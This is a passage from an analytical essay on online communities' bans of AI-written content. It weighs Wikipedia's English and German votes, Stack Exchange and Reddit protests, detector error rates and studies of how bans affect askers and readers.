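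The page views are averages for the decade to December 2025, and they count visits rather than individual readers. The Stack Exchange percentage makes the strikers look more representative than they were, because it compares them only with other moderators. Hundreds of ordinary contributors also signed the letter, but it's hard to say what share of all contributors they were. The network has no membership list, and a count of accounts would include people who asked a single question in 2011.

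Low turnout would matter much less if the voters were a random sample. If 316 of the 5,000 most active German editors had been chosen at random and 65.8% of them had supported the ban, support among all 5,000 would very probably lie between 61% and 71%. But the voters chose to vote, presumably because they cared about the issue. If 52% of the other 4,684 had been against the ban, most of the 5,000 would have opposed it.

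Nobody knows what those editors thought. If thousands of English editors had strongly objected to the March guideline, more than two would probably have said so. The low number is some evidence against strong opposition among people who follow policy discussions, but little evidence about people who don't follow them or who had only mild doubts.

The German result is also a reason to be cautious about the English one. The German vote drew about seven times as many people, and a third of them opposed the ban, compared with about one in twenty in the English discussion. The German rule was stricter, which may explain much of the difference. But a small discussion may also attract mainly people who already agree. The English discussion didn't even attract most of the people who clean up AI-written text, since over 200 had registered with the English cleanup project by then.

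### Three votes short of two-thirds

heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* describes the German result as a majority of "almost two-thirds". Wikimedia Deutschland's *The Challenge of Generative AI* (2026) calls it a clear majority. Both descriptions are accurate, but under the two-thirds rule that some opponents wanted, the ban would have failed.

The ban received 208 of 316 votes, or 65.8%. A two-thirds majority would have required 211. The ban would have reached two-thirds if three opponents had switched sides, four opponents had not voted, or eight more supporters had voted. We can't infer anything about what German editors as a whole wanted from a difference that small, but under a two-thirds rule it would have decided whether the edition had a ban.

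A two-thirds rule gives each opponent's vote the weight of two supporters' votes. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that simple majority rule is the only way of deciding between two options that always produces a result (which may be a tie), treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets a single changed vote break a tie. A two-thirds rule does not treat both options alike, because it favours whatever is already in place. If German Wikipedia had started with a ban and someone had proposed lifting it, the same rule would have let a third of the voters keep it.

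There can be good reasons to favour the existing rule. In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau suggested that more serious decisions should require a vote closer to unanimity, and more urgent ones a smaller majority. Opponents of the German ban in effect made his first point, and supporters worried about the amount of AI-written text already arriving could have replied with his second.

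The right threshold also depends on how easily editors can undo the decision. German editors can repeal the ban in another poll, so a simple majority seems enough for most of it. The case for two-thirds is stronger on the clause about permanent blocks, because a block affects one person and a later vote may not bring that person back. Either threshold is defensible if editors agree on it before voting starts, because once votes come in, everyone can see which side a higher threshold would help.

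### Why English Wikipedia doesn't just count

Opinion polls on German Wikipedia are decided by vote count, but on English Wikipedia whoever closes a discussion looks at the arguments first, which can change the result. In 2022, for example, three editors closed a request for comment on "article creation at scale", meaning the creation of articles in bulk. They rejected one proposed definition because it failed "on numbers" and because the comments in favour were "mostly wishy-washy". On another question, they checked whether the winner of a run-off was still ahead among people who had taken part in the original discussion.

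By this method, 46 people can decide as well as 460 if they raise all the important arguments. The fortieth person to complain about invented sources adds very little. But participants can't weigh an argument that nobody raised. A student whose first article was deleted within an hour, and who wasn't in the discussion, might have made a point that none of the regulars thought of.

The method also gives considerable power to the person who declares the result. That hardly mattered in March, when the margin was so wide, but it would have mattered with the German figure of 65.8%. In English Wikipedia's traditional discussions on appointing administrators, a few trusted editors normally use their judgement to decide the outcome when support is between 65% and 75%.

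### Who is entitled to decide

How much turnout matters depends on what gives a group the right to decide. Political philosophers have proposed several answers, which favour different people in these disputes.

In *After the Revolution?* (1970), the political scientist Robert Dahl set out the principle that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have a right to take part in that government. None of the refusals here meets that standard, because readers had no vote, but hardly any institution does. Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that taking the principle seriously means including anyone whom any possible decision might affect, which is nearly everybody.

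Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed a more workable version in 2010, in which people's power is proportional to their stake. A reader checking a film's release date has little at stake in how an editor drafted the article. A volunteer who spends every evening checking references has more, and a programmer wrongly suspended by a moderator has a great deal. On this view, each contributor should have more say than each reader. Still, Wikipedia has about 1.5 billion readers a month, and their small stakes can add up to a large one.

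Another answer is that the people who do the work should decide. John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people come to own something by mixing their labour with it, so long as they leave "enough, and as good" for others. Wikipedia's editors meet that condition better than most farmers do, since anyone can copy the whole encyclopedia and run it under different rules. But Locke was explaining how people acquire property, which doesn't show why some workers should make rules for the others. If doing the work gives people the right to decide, the thousands of editors who didn't vote have the same claim as those who did. Stack Exchange's moderators have a similar problem, because other people wrote most of the answers.

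The political theorist Bernard Manin argued in 1987 that a decision is legitimate because everyone could take part in deliberating about it, even if they don't all end up wanting the same thing. The English discussion does fairly well by this test, since any editor could join and the arguments are public. The German poll was open only to people with at least 200 edits to articles, 50 of them in the past year. This rule keeps out accounts created just to vote, but it also keeps out newcomers. The Stack Exchange strikers planned in private, which is normal for a strike but would be a poor way to make a rule. Reddit's moderators do worst, since they needn't consult their members at all.

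A procedure must also be fair to people accused of breaking the rule. In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, a discussion among people who run online forums, someone who has edited Wikipedia for 16 years describes being wrongly accused of adding AI-written text to an article that was mostly the editor's own work. The editor complained to English Wikipedia's elected arbitrators, who summarily dismissed the case, and to the Foundation's safety team, which refused the complaint without giving a reason. This is only one side's account, and the dispute is unresolved. If it is accurate, majority support for the rule does not make up for the way the editor was treated.

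Finally, one can judge a decision-maker by results. Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by deciding for themselves. Editors who have checked thousands of references probably know better than most readers what AI-written text does to an encyclopedia. David Estlund objects in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that being right doesn't give someone authority over others, just as a doctor may know what I should eat but can't order me to eat it.

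Estlund's objection has less force against Wikipedia's editors than against a government, because editors don't order readers to do anything, though it has more force when a moderator suspends someone. In any case, an appeal to results needs evidence, and there seems to be no comparison yet of either edition's accuracy before and after its ban.

Wikipedia's editors have a good claim to decide what they will review, because they do the work and follow a procedure for making decisions, but neither of these entitles them to say that readers agree.

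### What Ostrom found

Much of the best evidence on self-government by users comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she compared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems that people had shared, in some cases for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, for example, a 1517 rule forbade anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter.

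Ostrom found that the long-lasting systems tended to have eight features in common:

- clear boundaries around the resource and the group that may use it
- rules that suit local conditions
- a chance for most people affected by the everyday rules to help change them
- monitors who are users themselves or answer to the users
- penalties that start small and grow with repeated or serious offences
- cheap, quick ways to settle disputes
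- outside authorities that let the users organise
- in large systems, several layers of organisation

In 2010 Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 studies of such systems and found that the evidence mostly supported these principles.

Wikipedia has most of Ostrom's eight features. Each language edition writes its own rules, editors watch each other's work, and the Foundation mostly leaves articles to them. Stack Exchange's May 2023 instruction went against the seventh feature, the right of communities to govern themselves, because it stopped them from enforcing rules they had made. But Stack Overflow's moderators had departed from the fifth, graduated penalties, by going straight to 30-day suspensions. The German ban is closer to Ostrom's pattern because it reserves permanent blocks for repeat offenders. The accused editor's complaint, if fair, is about the sixth,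 accessible ways to resolve disputes.

The comparison with Törbel's pasture supports contributors more than it supports readers. Cows use up grass, but readers don't use up an article. They can use up reviewers' time, and it helps the editors' case that the people who supply that time also make the rules. But Törbel's farmers managed their pasture for themselves, whereas Wikimedia Deutschland's *KI und Freies Wissen* (2025) describes Wikipedia as a digital commons that serves the general public and not just a few people. Tarkowski and Valdelli's *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop* (2026) also treats it as a commons. If the public is the intended beneficiary, it isn't enough for the editors to be content with how Wikipedia is managed.

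Ostrom was also mainly explaining why some commons last, and a commons can last while treating some people badly. The economist Bina Agarwal reported in 2001 that community forestry groups in India and Nepal that were supposed to be open to everyone often left women out. When a group closed a forest to let it recover, women had to walk further for firewood, though few had helped make the rule. Someone who would like to write for Wikipedia but can't without a language model is in a somewhat similar position.

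### What the absent want

There is very little evidence about what readers think. The Foundation's 2024 trial of AI summaries collected responses only from people who had installed experimental software. No one appears to have run a representative survey on whether Wikipedia's readers want such summaries, or would mind if a model drafted an article and a human then checked it.

Readers' behaviour gives some indication of what they want. Wikimedia Deutschland reports that people who have read an AI overview visit the listed sources only half as often. Many readers, then, will accept a machine-written summary when one appears. But Google puts the summary in front of them, and those who stop there may be satisfied or just in a hurry. Readers who accept summaries on Google may also still object to them on Wikipedia.

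At least one supporter of the English guideline doesn't assume that readers already agree. In comments to Adair, Barkeep49 hoped that "we can get our readers to understand the advantages" of an encyclopedia written by humans.

Newcomers are a little easier to study because they leave a record. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* looks at how new contributors in the organisation's training programmes used AI in 2025. Wiki Education warns them not to paste in a chatbot's text, because the cited sources often don't support it, but encourages them to use AI to find gaps in articles and look for sources. This is evidence of what helps newcomers write acceptable articles, but not of what rules they would choose.

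McGrady's study of two decades of moderation records suggests that established editors and newcomers can have different interests. He found that moderation had changed in ways that seem to put quality first while making it harder to recruit and keep volunteers. According to Techdirt, English Wikipedia had almost 1,800 administrators in 2011, more than twice as many as now. A ban on AI-written text could make the problem worse by adding another rule for beginners to break. It could also help beginners if reviewers spent less time on generated articles and more on people who write their own. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

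Editors in other languages have reached different conclusions about AI. Since April 2025, Korean Wikipedia's editors have had WikiVault, a tool for translating and writing articles with AI. Wikimedia Deutschland reports that it is very popular there. Its inventor, Ykhwong, describes it as a "starting assistant" for beginners, not a replacement for editors. On the Wikipedia in Kannada, a language of southern India, a contributor called Pavanaja considers AI-assisted writing a "game changer", though checking the facts still takes a long time.

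The Greenlandic Wikipedia received so many faulty AI-assisted translations that its administrator, Kenneth Wehr, asked whether it should continue at all, and it has since closed. Wehr is not a native speaker of Greenlandic. In an edition that small, one person may be most of the community, so a vote can have close to 100% turnout and still be almost no evidence of what the language's speakers want.

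Programs could create Wikipedia articles before language models existed. The Wikipedia in Cebuano, a language of the southern Philippines, has over six million articles, the second-most of any edition, but relatively few active users. According to Pew Research Center, Lsjbot, a program built by the linguist Sverker Johansson, creates articles there. The English and German votes don't bind editions like this one, and they aren't evidence that Wikipedians everywhere oppose AI.

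There is least evidence about people who need AI to contribute. A dyslexic historian, for example, might know a local battle thoroughly, have all the sources, and be able to dictate notes, but struggle to turn them into paragraphs. Neither the English guideline nor the German ban lets her have a model write the article from her notes. A second-language writer who needs more than light corrections has the same problem. No one appears to have counted these people or asked them what they would accept.

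The voting rules make this worse. German Wikipedia requires 200 article edits to vote, so someone who can't write without a model will probably never qualify, and the editors who voted were, almost by definition, people who could manage without AI. The ban also covers discussion pages, so a person who needs a model to write fluent German can't use one to argue for changing the ban.

Others may stay silent because they expect a hostile reception. In January 2026 Christophe Henner, a former chair of the Wikimedia Foundation's board, published an essay on Wikipedia's future that he had written with help from Anthropic's model Claude. The Signpost reprinted it under a note advising anyone who found this "offensive, disturbing or unpleasant" not to read it. Henner has been a Wikimedian for 20 years and could presumably ignore such a note, but a newcomer with shaky English who received one might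 not post again.

### Whether the hosts are more representative

Hosts that cite readers' interests have no mandate from readers either. Even the Foundation's community votes are for people who edit. On Wikimedia Phabricator, where staff and volunteers plan technical work, one participant in a discussion of election rules suggested requiring more than 300 edits, at least 30 of them in the past six months. Of the four hosts, only the charity behind Archive of Our Own offers readers a vote, through its ten-dollar membership.

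Companies can reply that their users vote by leaving. The economist Albert Hirschman called this "exit" in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), as opposed to "voice", which means staying and complaining. Exit puts pressure on a host, and even people without accounts can use it, but it is a poor guide to what people want. Programmers have left Stack Overflow in large numbers, some because a chatbot was quicker, some because other users were rude, and some over the OpenAI deal, so the company could use the same fall in traffic to justify either more AI or less.

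Hosts have one advantage in being able to survey people. The Foundation already asks readers about details such as their age. If it asked 1,000 randomly chosen readers about AI summaries, and most of them answered, it would know readers' overall view to within about three percentage points. A larger sample could include enough people reading in a second language to report their views separately. Wikimedia Deutschland could also ask its more than 116,000 members, over 350 times as many people as voted on the German ban, although people who join a charity aren't typical readers.

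A survey wouldn't oblige editors to review text they don't want to review, but it would weaken one side's case. If most readers wanted checked summaries, editors who refused them could still defend the decision as their own, but not as protecting readers' wishes. If most readers preferred articles written by people, the Foundation would find it much harder to justify the next AI feature in their name.

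## What refusal protects, and what it costs people who ask and read

Nobody has asked most readers what they want, but researchers can still study how a ban affects them. A ban may keep errors out of an encyclopedia, and it may also leave questions unanswered for longer. The best evidence on errors comes from English Wikipedia, and the best evidence on delayed answers comes from Stack Exchange.

### How much AI-written text there is

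In October 2026, IEEE Spectrum interviewed Lebleu of WikiProject AI Cleanup. Lebleu had worked with Pangram Labs, which sells an AI-text detector, to estimate how much AI-written text English Wikipedia receives. The detector flagged about 20% of new articles and drafts as AI-written in late 2025, and 15 to 16% in early 2026. These figures appear in Le Fil IA's *Comment les éditeurs de Wikipédia font en sorte que l'encyclopédie reste rédigée* (2026), a French summary of the interview. AI agents wrote the summary and published it without human review.

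Many drafts never become articles, so 20% isn't the share of AI-written text that readers see. It is still far higher than an earlier estimate. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, by Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, used two other detectors on 2,909 English articles from August 2024 and found significant AI-written content in "as many as 5%" of them (reported in Bayer, 2024, *"As many as 5%" of new English Wikipedia articles*). Wikipedia may have less AI-written text than the web in general. According to a study quoted in infoDOCKET's *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (2026), Pangram classified about 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025.

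The narrower guideline of November 2025 fits the timing of the fall in early 2026 better than English Wikipedia's ban, which only took effect on 20 March.

The detector may also have started to miss more AI-written pages. Suppose people use a model for 22% of new pages. If Pangram catches 90% of those, it will flag about 20% of all new pages. If people then switch to newer models and Pangram catches only 70%, it will flag about 15%, although the true share hasn't changed. Lebleu said nobody knew whether the rules or the newer models explained the fall, and that it was too early to measure the ban's effect.

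*Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), from Wiki Education, the charity that trains students to edit Wikipedia, shows a similar fall. The share of students' work that Pangram flagged peaked in spring 2025 and then dropped to just above 10%. In autumn 2025, before either guideline existed, the charity began warning students and emailing those whose text Pangram flagged. This suggests that teaching newcomers can reduce AI-written text without a site-wide ban. But the charity can't reliably tell how much Pangram misses, so better-disguised text could explain part of this fall too.

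### Citations that don't support the claim

Models that search for real sources invent fewer references, but they often misstate what those sources contain. Wiki Education ran 3,078 articles by its participants through the AI detector Pangram, and staff checked by hand the 178 it flagged. Only 7% of the flagged articles cited nonexistent sources, but more than two-thirds contained claims that the cited source didn't support.

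*維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026) reports that an article about the beetle *Estola albosignata* cited one German and one French source. Both were real, but neither was relevant, and the French one was about a different species. Translation can also produce citations that don't support the text. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* describes a draft about the French family La Bourdonnaye, by translators whom a non-profit pays and encourages to use language models. The draft cited a particular page of a book for the family's origins, but when Lebleu looked the page up, it didn't mention the family.

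These errors take longer to find than invented references. An editor can often discover in a minute that a book doesn't exist, but has to find a real book and read the cited page to learn that it doesn't support the claim. A member of the cleanup project has written a program that compares claims with their sources. It also relies on a language model and makes mistakes, but it can pick out the obvious cases.

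The problem remained in the autumn of 2026. Sage Ross, Wiki Education's chief technology officer, said that current models can get facts right and suggest relevant sources, but that connecting a particular claim to a particular source "is where AI usually completely breaks down" (Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026)). Oliver Wunsch, who teaches art history at Boston College, had found an unsupported claim in every flagged text he checked.

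This is good evidence about text that Pangram flags, but not about all text that people write with AI. If someone checks a model's draft and rewrites most of it, Pangram may not flag the result, and the error count would then leave it out. Human editors also misdescribe sources, and Wiki Education gives no failure rate for the articles that Pangram didn't flag, so we can't tell how much worse the flagged ones were.

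A ban on writing articles with AI also doesn't stop editors from citing AI-written sources. The French news outlet Next has identified about 20,000 French-language news sites that consist largely of AI-generated text. In November 2026, LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026) reported that more than 30,000 Wikipedia references pointed to 2,187 of these sites. An editor who writes an article without AI can still copy a model's mistake from one of them.

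### How often detectors accuse the wrong person

Detectors have improved since Stack Exchange found that the ones it tested wrongly flagged about a third of human posts. In Wiki Education's test, Pangram flagged no student work from before ChatGPT. That is reassuring, but how reassuring depends on the sample size. If a detector flags none of 500 human-written articles, its true error rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or 60 false alarms per 10,000 articles.

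Even a low error rate matters when most text is human-written. Brooks and colleagues set their detectors to flag no more than 1% of articles that predate ChatGPT. At that rate, the detectors would wrongly flag up to 29 of the 2,909 newer articles. They flagged about 5% of the newer articles, or roughly 145, so as many as a fifth of those may have been human-written.

Old articles may also be too easy a test for detectors. People who read chatbots' answers every day may start to write somewhat like them, and an editor who uses a model for permitted copyedits may trigger a detector without breaking the rule. Pangram flagged the work of some students who had not generated any text, because the Wikipedia articles they were editing already contained AI-written text.

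Pew Research Center therefore uses Pangram to follow trends across large collections of web pages, but not to judge individual pages. When it compared two versions of the detector, their overall percentages were fairly close. Some of the largest differences were on pages from before ChatGPT, where almost any flag is a mistake.

English Wikipedia's rules are similarly cautious. 林 explains that a high detector score alone doesn't justify speedy deletion. WikiProject AI Cleanup's guide advises volunteers who aren't sure to ask the editor, and its *Signs of AI writing* warns that many of the signs also occur in editorials, blogs and fan fiction. These safeguards should reduce false accusations, but nobody appears to have counted how many still happen. Pang and colleagues mention Stack Exchange users who complained that moderators had wrongly deleted their answers, but nobody appears to have counted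 those cases either.

### What bans did on Stack Exchange

*The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest study of how a ban affects people who ask questions. It compares the 18 Stack Exchange communities that had officially banned AI-written text by April 2023 with the rest, from ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 to 8 April 2023.

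They used a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a site with a ban goes from 100 questions a week to 104, while similar sites without one go from 100 to 92. Looking only at the first site, we would conclude that the ban added 4 questions. But the other sites suggest that it would have lost 8 without the ban, so the estimated effect is 12:

effect = (change at sites with a ban) − (change at sites without one)

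The method assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way if nobody had adopted a ban. To make this more plausible, the researchers matched communities on characteristics such as age, subject, number of questions and number of deleted answers. This left 15 communities with bans and 85 without. The two groups changed in roughly the same way in the weeks just before the bans, though their numbers of questions had differed in some earlier weeks.

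After a ban, the number of questions rose by 13% on average, but the number of answers per question didn't change. The share of questions that got an accepted answer (one the asker marked as solving the problem) within eight hours fell by 3.3 percentage points, about a fifth of the 16.3% average.

In communities outside science and technology, such as those about languages, hobbies and culture, questions rose by roughly a quarter and the share with a quick accepted answer fell by 6.7 percentage points. Neither measure changed significantly in science and technology communities.

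| | Questions | Quick accepted answers |
|---|---|---|
| All communities | +13% | −3.3 points |
| Science and technology | No clear change | No clear change |
| Other subjects | About +25% | −6.7 points |
| All communities, alternative method | No clear change | No clear change |
| Other subjects, alternative method | About +18% | −11.4 points |

Because communities adopted their bans at different times, an ordinary calculation partly compares late adopters with communities that already have a ban, which can distort the result. The alternative method used by Ma and colleagues compares each community only with those that had not yet adopted a ban. With this method, the effects were no longer statistically significant across all communities, but they were significant for communities outside science and technology. The 13% figure is therefore less secure than the finding for non-technical sites.

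The increase is also small in absolute terms. A typical community in the sample received about 15 questions a week, so 13% means about two more. The study had only about five weeks of data from before a typical ban, but the results held when the researchers kept only bans with at least a month of earlier data.

### Why questions rose and quick answers fell

The researchers suggest that a ban leads people to expect an answer from a human, which attracts questions that ChatGPT handles badly. To test this, they gave ChatGPT 1,612 questions from across the network, and two people rated its answers from 1 to 5 by comparing them with accepted human answers. The average rating was 3.4. Consistent with the researchers' explanation, questions increased only in communities where ChatGPT had scored poorly, and quick accepted answers decreased only where it had scored well.

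The evidence that people came for human company is weaker. The researchers scored how social the language of each community's questions was, and found a statistically significant rise in questions only in the more social half of communities. But the less social half had a slightly larger estimated rise, about 14% compared with 11%, which was too imprecise to be significant.

The loss of AI-written answers is also unlikely to explain the whole fall in quick solutions. A detector attributed only 3.6% of the answers to a model, and with about one answer per question, that is fewer than four AI-written answers per hundred questions. Unless the detector missed a great many, askers would have had to accept almost all of them within eight hours to explain a fall of 3.3 percentage points. A more likely explanation is that the questions became harder. After a ban they were longer and more subjective,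 and in non-technical communities the answers also became longer. Someone who asks how to word a letter to an estranged brother will probably wait longer for a good answer than someone who asks what a word means.

An accepted answer isn't always correct. ChatGPT's answers often looked right to people who couldn't check them, and those are the people who decide whether to accept an answer. Some of the quick solutions that a ban removed may have been wrong, in which case the asker was better off waiting. The study doesn't measure how many were wrong. But quick acceptances fell most where ChatGPT's answers were relatively good, so some askers probably lost useful help.

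Other research also suggests that a ban has drawbacks. Guohou Shan and Liangfei Qiu found that people who used AI tools contributed almost 17% more answers a day than those who didn't, according to the University of Florida's *Using AI tools empowers and burdens users in online Q&A communities*. Their answers were about 23% shorter and easier to read. But people who relied heavily on the tools took part less, and a ban applies equally to them and to the users who contribute more.

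### A study that found the opposite

Wang and Zheng (2024), in *Can Banning AI-generated Content Save User-Generated Q&A Platforms?*, found that both questions and answers declined under a ban. Their explanation is that a ban makes answering more work, so people answer less, and others then have less reason to ask.

The two studies looked at very different groups of questions. Ma and colleagues say the earlier study was dominated by Stack Overflow, which received more than 100,000 questions in November 2022. No community in their own matched sample had more than about 525 questions in any week, so Stack Overflow can't have been in it. Ma and colleagues also weighted each community's weekly figures similarly, regardless of the community's size.

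Both results could therefore be right. A 5% drop in questions at Stack Overflow would be a loss of more than a thousand a week, while two extra questions at each of 15 small sites would add only 30. The difference is also less surprising because Ma and colleagues found no increase in science and technology even without Stack Overflow.

Stack Overflow is hard to study this way because its ban came within a week of ChatGPT's release, when programmers were already starting to take their questions to the chatbot. Few other sites were losing users in the same way, so few could serve as a comparison. *Unraveling the Impact*, by Borwankar, Khern-am-nuai and Kannan, used Reddit as the comparison and studied how the language of answers changed after the ban. Ma and colleagues summarise the result as changes in tone and complexity, which doesn't show whether the answers got better.

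### What a ban costs an asker now

These data all come from ChatGPT's first months. Ma and colleagues tested a model whose knowledge ended in September 2021 and which was poor at long chains of reasoning. They think this weakness partly explains why they found no effect in science and technology, and they warn that the gap between subjects may shrink. Today's models are far stronger at programming and mathematics. If a ban removes quick answers where AI is reliable, one adopted now might slow answers on technical sites too.

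In early 2023 many people had never used a chatbot, so a stranger who pasted in its answer was sometimes doing them a favour. Now people can usually get that kind of answer themselves in seconds, and someone who posts on a forum in 2026 has often tried a chatbot already. The 217 people Pang and colleagues surveyed increasingly used AI for convenience, but they still went to communities with complex or ambiguous questions, or when they needed an answer they could trust. A member who replies with chatbot text gives them the kind of answer they were trying to avoid.

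Refusal does more harm to people who don't know how to question a chatbot well, or who get no reply from anyone else. In *Expressly forbid 'AI' generated content*, a discussion on a privacy forum, one member opposed a blanket ban because AI had helped when human answers had not. The same member recalled a moderator's advice to put a question to an AI search engine before posting it. A forum that sends people to a chatbot but forbids them to post what they learn makes them do the research twice. It could let members quote a chatbot's answer, with a label, and ask whether it is right.

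A ban harms an encyclopedia's readers mainly by leaving some articles unwritten. No one has measured this harm, and it is probably greatest in small languages and neglected subjects, where years may pass before a person writes the missing articles.

### Objections that better models could remove

Better models could remove the objection that AI makes errors, perhaps soon. Jimmy Wales told AFP in June 2026 that AI was not yet trustworthy enough to play a direct part in editing articles (Kitson). He has also called Grokipedia, xAI's machine-written rival, a "cartoon imitation" of an encyclopedia (Sen and Strumpf, 2026, *Wikipedia Founder Sees No Threat From Musk's Grokipedia*). His opinion deserves some weight because he has watched Wikipedia for 25 years, but he has a reason to prefer Wikipedia.

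At least one test suggests otherwise. In 2024 the research organisation FutureHouse had an AI system write articles about human genes from scientific papers. Reviewers who didn't know where each statement came from found the system's statements better supported than those in Wikipedia's articles. A system that researchers built for scientific papers is very different from the chatbot a hurried student uses, but the result suggests that machine writing can avoid unsupported citations. There seems to be no similar comparison across ordinary subjects using the models of late 2026.

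Wikipedia's editors could run a test themselves by mixing 300 machine-written articles with 300 by new human editors and checking every citation without knowing which were which. If they found no serious fault in the machine-written articles, the true rate of seriously faulty ones would very probably be below 1%. At two hours an article, checking the machine-written articles would take 200 volunteers three hours each. The human articles would show whether editors were holding machines to a standard that people don't meet.

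A good result would justify allowing the method that editors had tested, but not AI-written text in general, because people would also paste in text from older and cheaper models, and reviewers couldn't tell the difference by looking. Editors already approve bots one at a time for particular tasks, and they could do the same for a system that drafts articles.

Two problems might remain even if AI models stop making errors. Wunsch observed that chatbots use free web pages more than authoritative books and articles behind paywalls. This depends on access as much as ability, since even a more capable model can't cite a book it can't read. The study of AI-written websites found no significant evidence that they had made the web less accurate, but did find evidence that texts were becoming more alike in meaning. If one model drafted thousands of articles, they could all be correct and still leave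 out the same things. Editors could reasonably limit how much any one system writes, even after it passes an accuracy test.

### Objections that would remain

Better models make it harder to know which contributors to trust. Wikipedia's editors used to judge a stranger partly by whether their writing was coherent and showed knowledge of the subject. Ross said that AI "really breaks down those signals". It also lets people promoting a product imitate an encyclopedia's neutral tone on a large scale. Before lifting a ban, a community would need other signs of good faith, such as a record of careful edits or honest disclosure of the tools used.

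Accountability also remains a problem, but mainly with programs that act alone, such as TomWikiAssist. When a person posts the text, a community can respond with something milder than a ban. Wiki Education's staff remove flagged text, which may go back if the participant can quote a passage supporting each claim. This procedure puts the work of confirming claims on the person who wanted to use AI, but someone still has to run it. Wiki Education has paid staff to do so, while Wikipedia's patrollers are volunteers.

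Better models can't supply human company. In *AI Content Policy*, a discussion among people learning Chinese, one member thought AI's answers might well be better than most people's but still had "a strong preference for human answers". Many questions there are implicitly about a learner's own experience or a native speaker's instinct, and a model has neither, however good its Chinese is.

The same is true, with more at stake, in forums for people recovering from opioid addiction. In *Follow the Rules (or Not)*, Mittal, Kasson and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4, a 2023 model, respond to posts from five such subreddits and compared its replies with the communities' norms. About 85% avoided overloading the reader with information and 60% offered reassurance, but 35% broke a norm against telling people what to do. A better model would probably do better on all three. But members also expect helpers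 to draw on their own recovery, and a more capable model could only invent a more convincing one. A ban on AI replies that pose as a member's experience should therefore be permanent. The ban needn't cover a labelled reply that lists local clinics, since that deceives nobody. r/Suboxone, one of the five subreddits, already has a rule encouraging members to disclose AI use.

Communities could ask members whether they would accept AI-written text that was as accurate as the best human work. The answers would show how far a ban depends on a preference for human company. Only members who say yes would have a reason to review the ban as models improve.

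The last objection, that nobody asked the volunteers, applies however good the model is. A host could have met it in 2023, even with a poor model, by asking volunteers before building features or signing deals. Because the objection is to features and deals that a host imposes, it gives no reason to keep a ban that the community wants to lift. But a host that overrules a ban because the models have improved would repeat the original mistake of acting without the volunteers' consent, even if it is right about the models.

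## Whether refusal lasts when the host holds the power

A host that wants to overrule its volunteers usually can, because it owns the servers and controls the software. Some hosts have backed down anyway, though a few later took back part of what they had conceded.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it or stay and complain, which Albert Hirschman called exit and voice. Managers notice when people leave but have to guess why. They learn the reason from complaints but can ignore them.

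The possibility of exit can strengthen voice, because managers listen more carefully to people who might leave, but actual exit can weaken it. Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though lorries competed with them. The customers who cared most about good service had switched to lorries, and those who remained didn't complain loudly enough. Loyalty, meaning attachment to the organisation, makes demanding members stay long enough to press for changes. Hirschman thought that members become more loyal when they have real influence, or believe they do.

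Strikes fall between exit and voice, because strikers withdraw their work but intend to come back. Wu and colleagues apply this idea to Stack Exchange, where contributors had complained for years without much effect and most had nowhere comparable to go.

Hirschman counted both a customer's complaint and a citizen's vote as voice. *Effective Voice* (Frey and Schneider, 2020) separates them. "Affective voice" expresses a view and tries to persuade, while "effective voice" has a binding effect through a process that everyone can see. Frey and Schneider suggest several ways to give members effective voice, such as letting them elect and remove their moderators, or obliging the host to act once a petition has enough signatures. In Madrid, for example, the city council must consider, but need not adopt, any proposal that 1% of the population supports on its website.

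A binding vote can still be worthless if the turnout threshold is too high. In 2009 Facebook let users vote on a change to its policies, but the result would be binding only if 30% of active users, or about 60 million people, voted. About 600,000 did. Under the same rule, English Wikipedia's ban on AI-written text would have needed votes from about 12,000 of its 40,000 contributors, and fewer than 50 voted.

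Exit is also a weaker threat online than it looks, because someone who leaves a subreddit in disgust usually keeps using Reddit. Frey and Schneider point out that a company can even use the departure to target its advertising better.

### The Reddit blackout

On 18 April 2023 Reddit announced that it would charge for its API, the service that lets outside programs read and write posts. Developers had used the API for free to build moderation tools and independent apps for reading the site. The developer of one popular app, Apollo, calculated that he would owe about $20 million a year, and shut it down on 30 June. The moderators of r/Blind warned that without such apps they could no longer moderate from their phones.

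On 12 June, a week after the Stack Exchange strike letter appeared, Reddit moderators began closing their subreddits or blocking new posts. More than 7,000 subreddits took part. The organisers had planned a 48-hour protest, but many moderators kept their subreddits closed longer. Reddit then warned these moderators that it might replace them. Some subreddits reopened but protested in other ways. r/Art accepted only pictures of the comedian John Oliver, and others labelled themselves as adult content to disrupt advertising. On 21 July the company took over r/malefashionadvice through its own account and looked for new moderators.

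The moderators won exemptions for moderation tools and for non-commercial apps that help disabled people. Reddit had also said academic researchers could keep using the API for free. Other apps that used it heavily had to pay from the planned date.

AI training was part of Reddit's reasoning from the start. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, told The New York Times that Reddit's data was valuable and that the company didn't need to give all of that value to some of the world's largest companies for free. But this doesn't explain why Apollo had to pay, since it wasn't training a model and Reddit could have exempted reading apps as it exempted accessibility apps. Independent apps also didn't show Reddit's advertisements, which mattered to a company preparing to sell shares. Even in the third quarter of 2026, advertising brought in 94.7% of Reddit's revenue, while everything else, including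 data licences, came to $48 million, according to Fischer (2026) in *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search*. AI was a real reason for charging, but probably not the main reason for charging the apps.

The moderators weren't refusing AI either. They wanted outside programs to keep access to Reddit, much as Stack Exchange's strikers wanted the data dump back.

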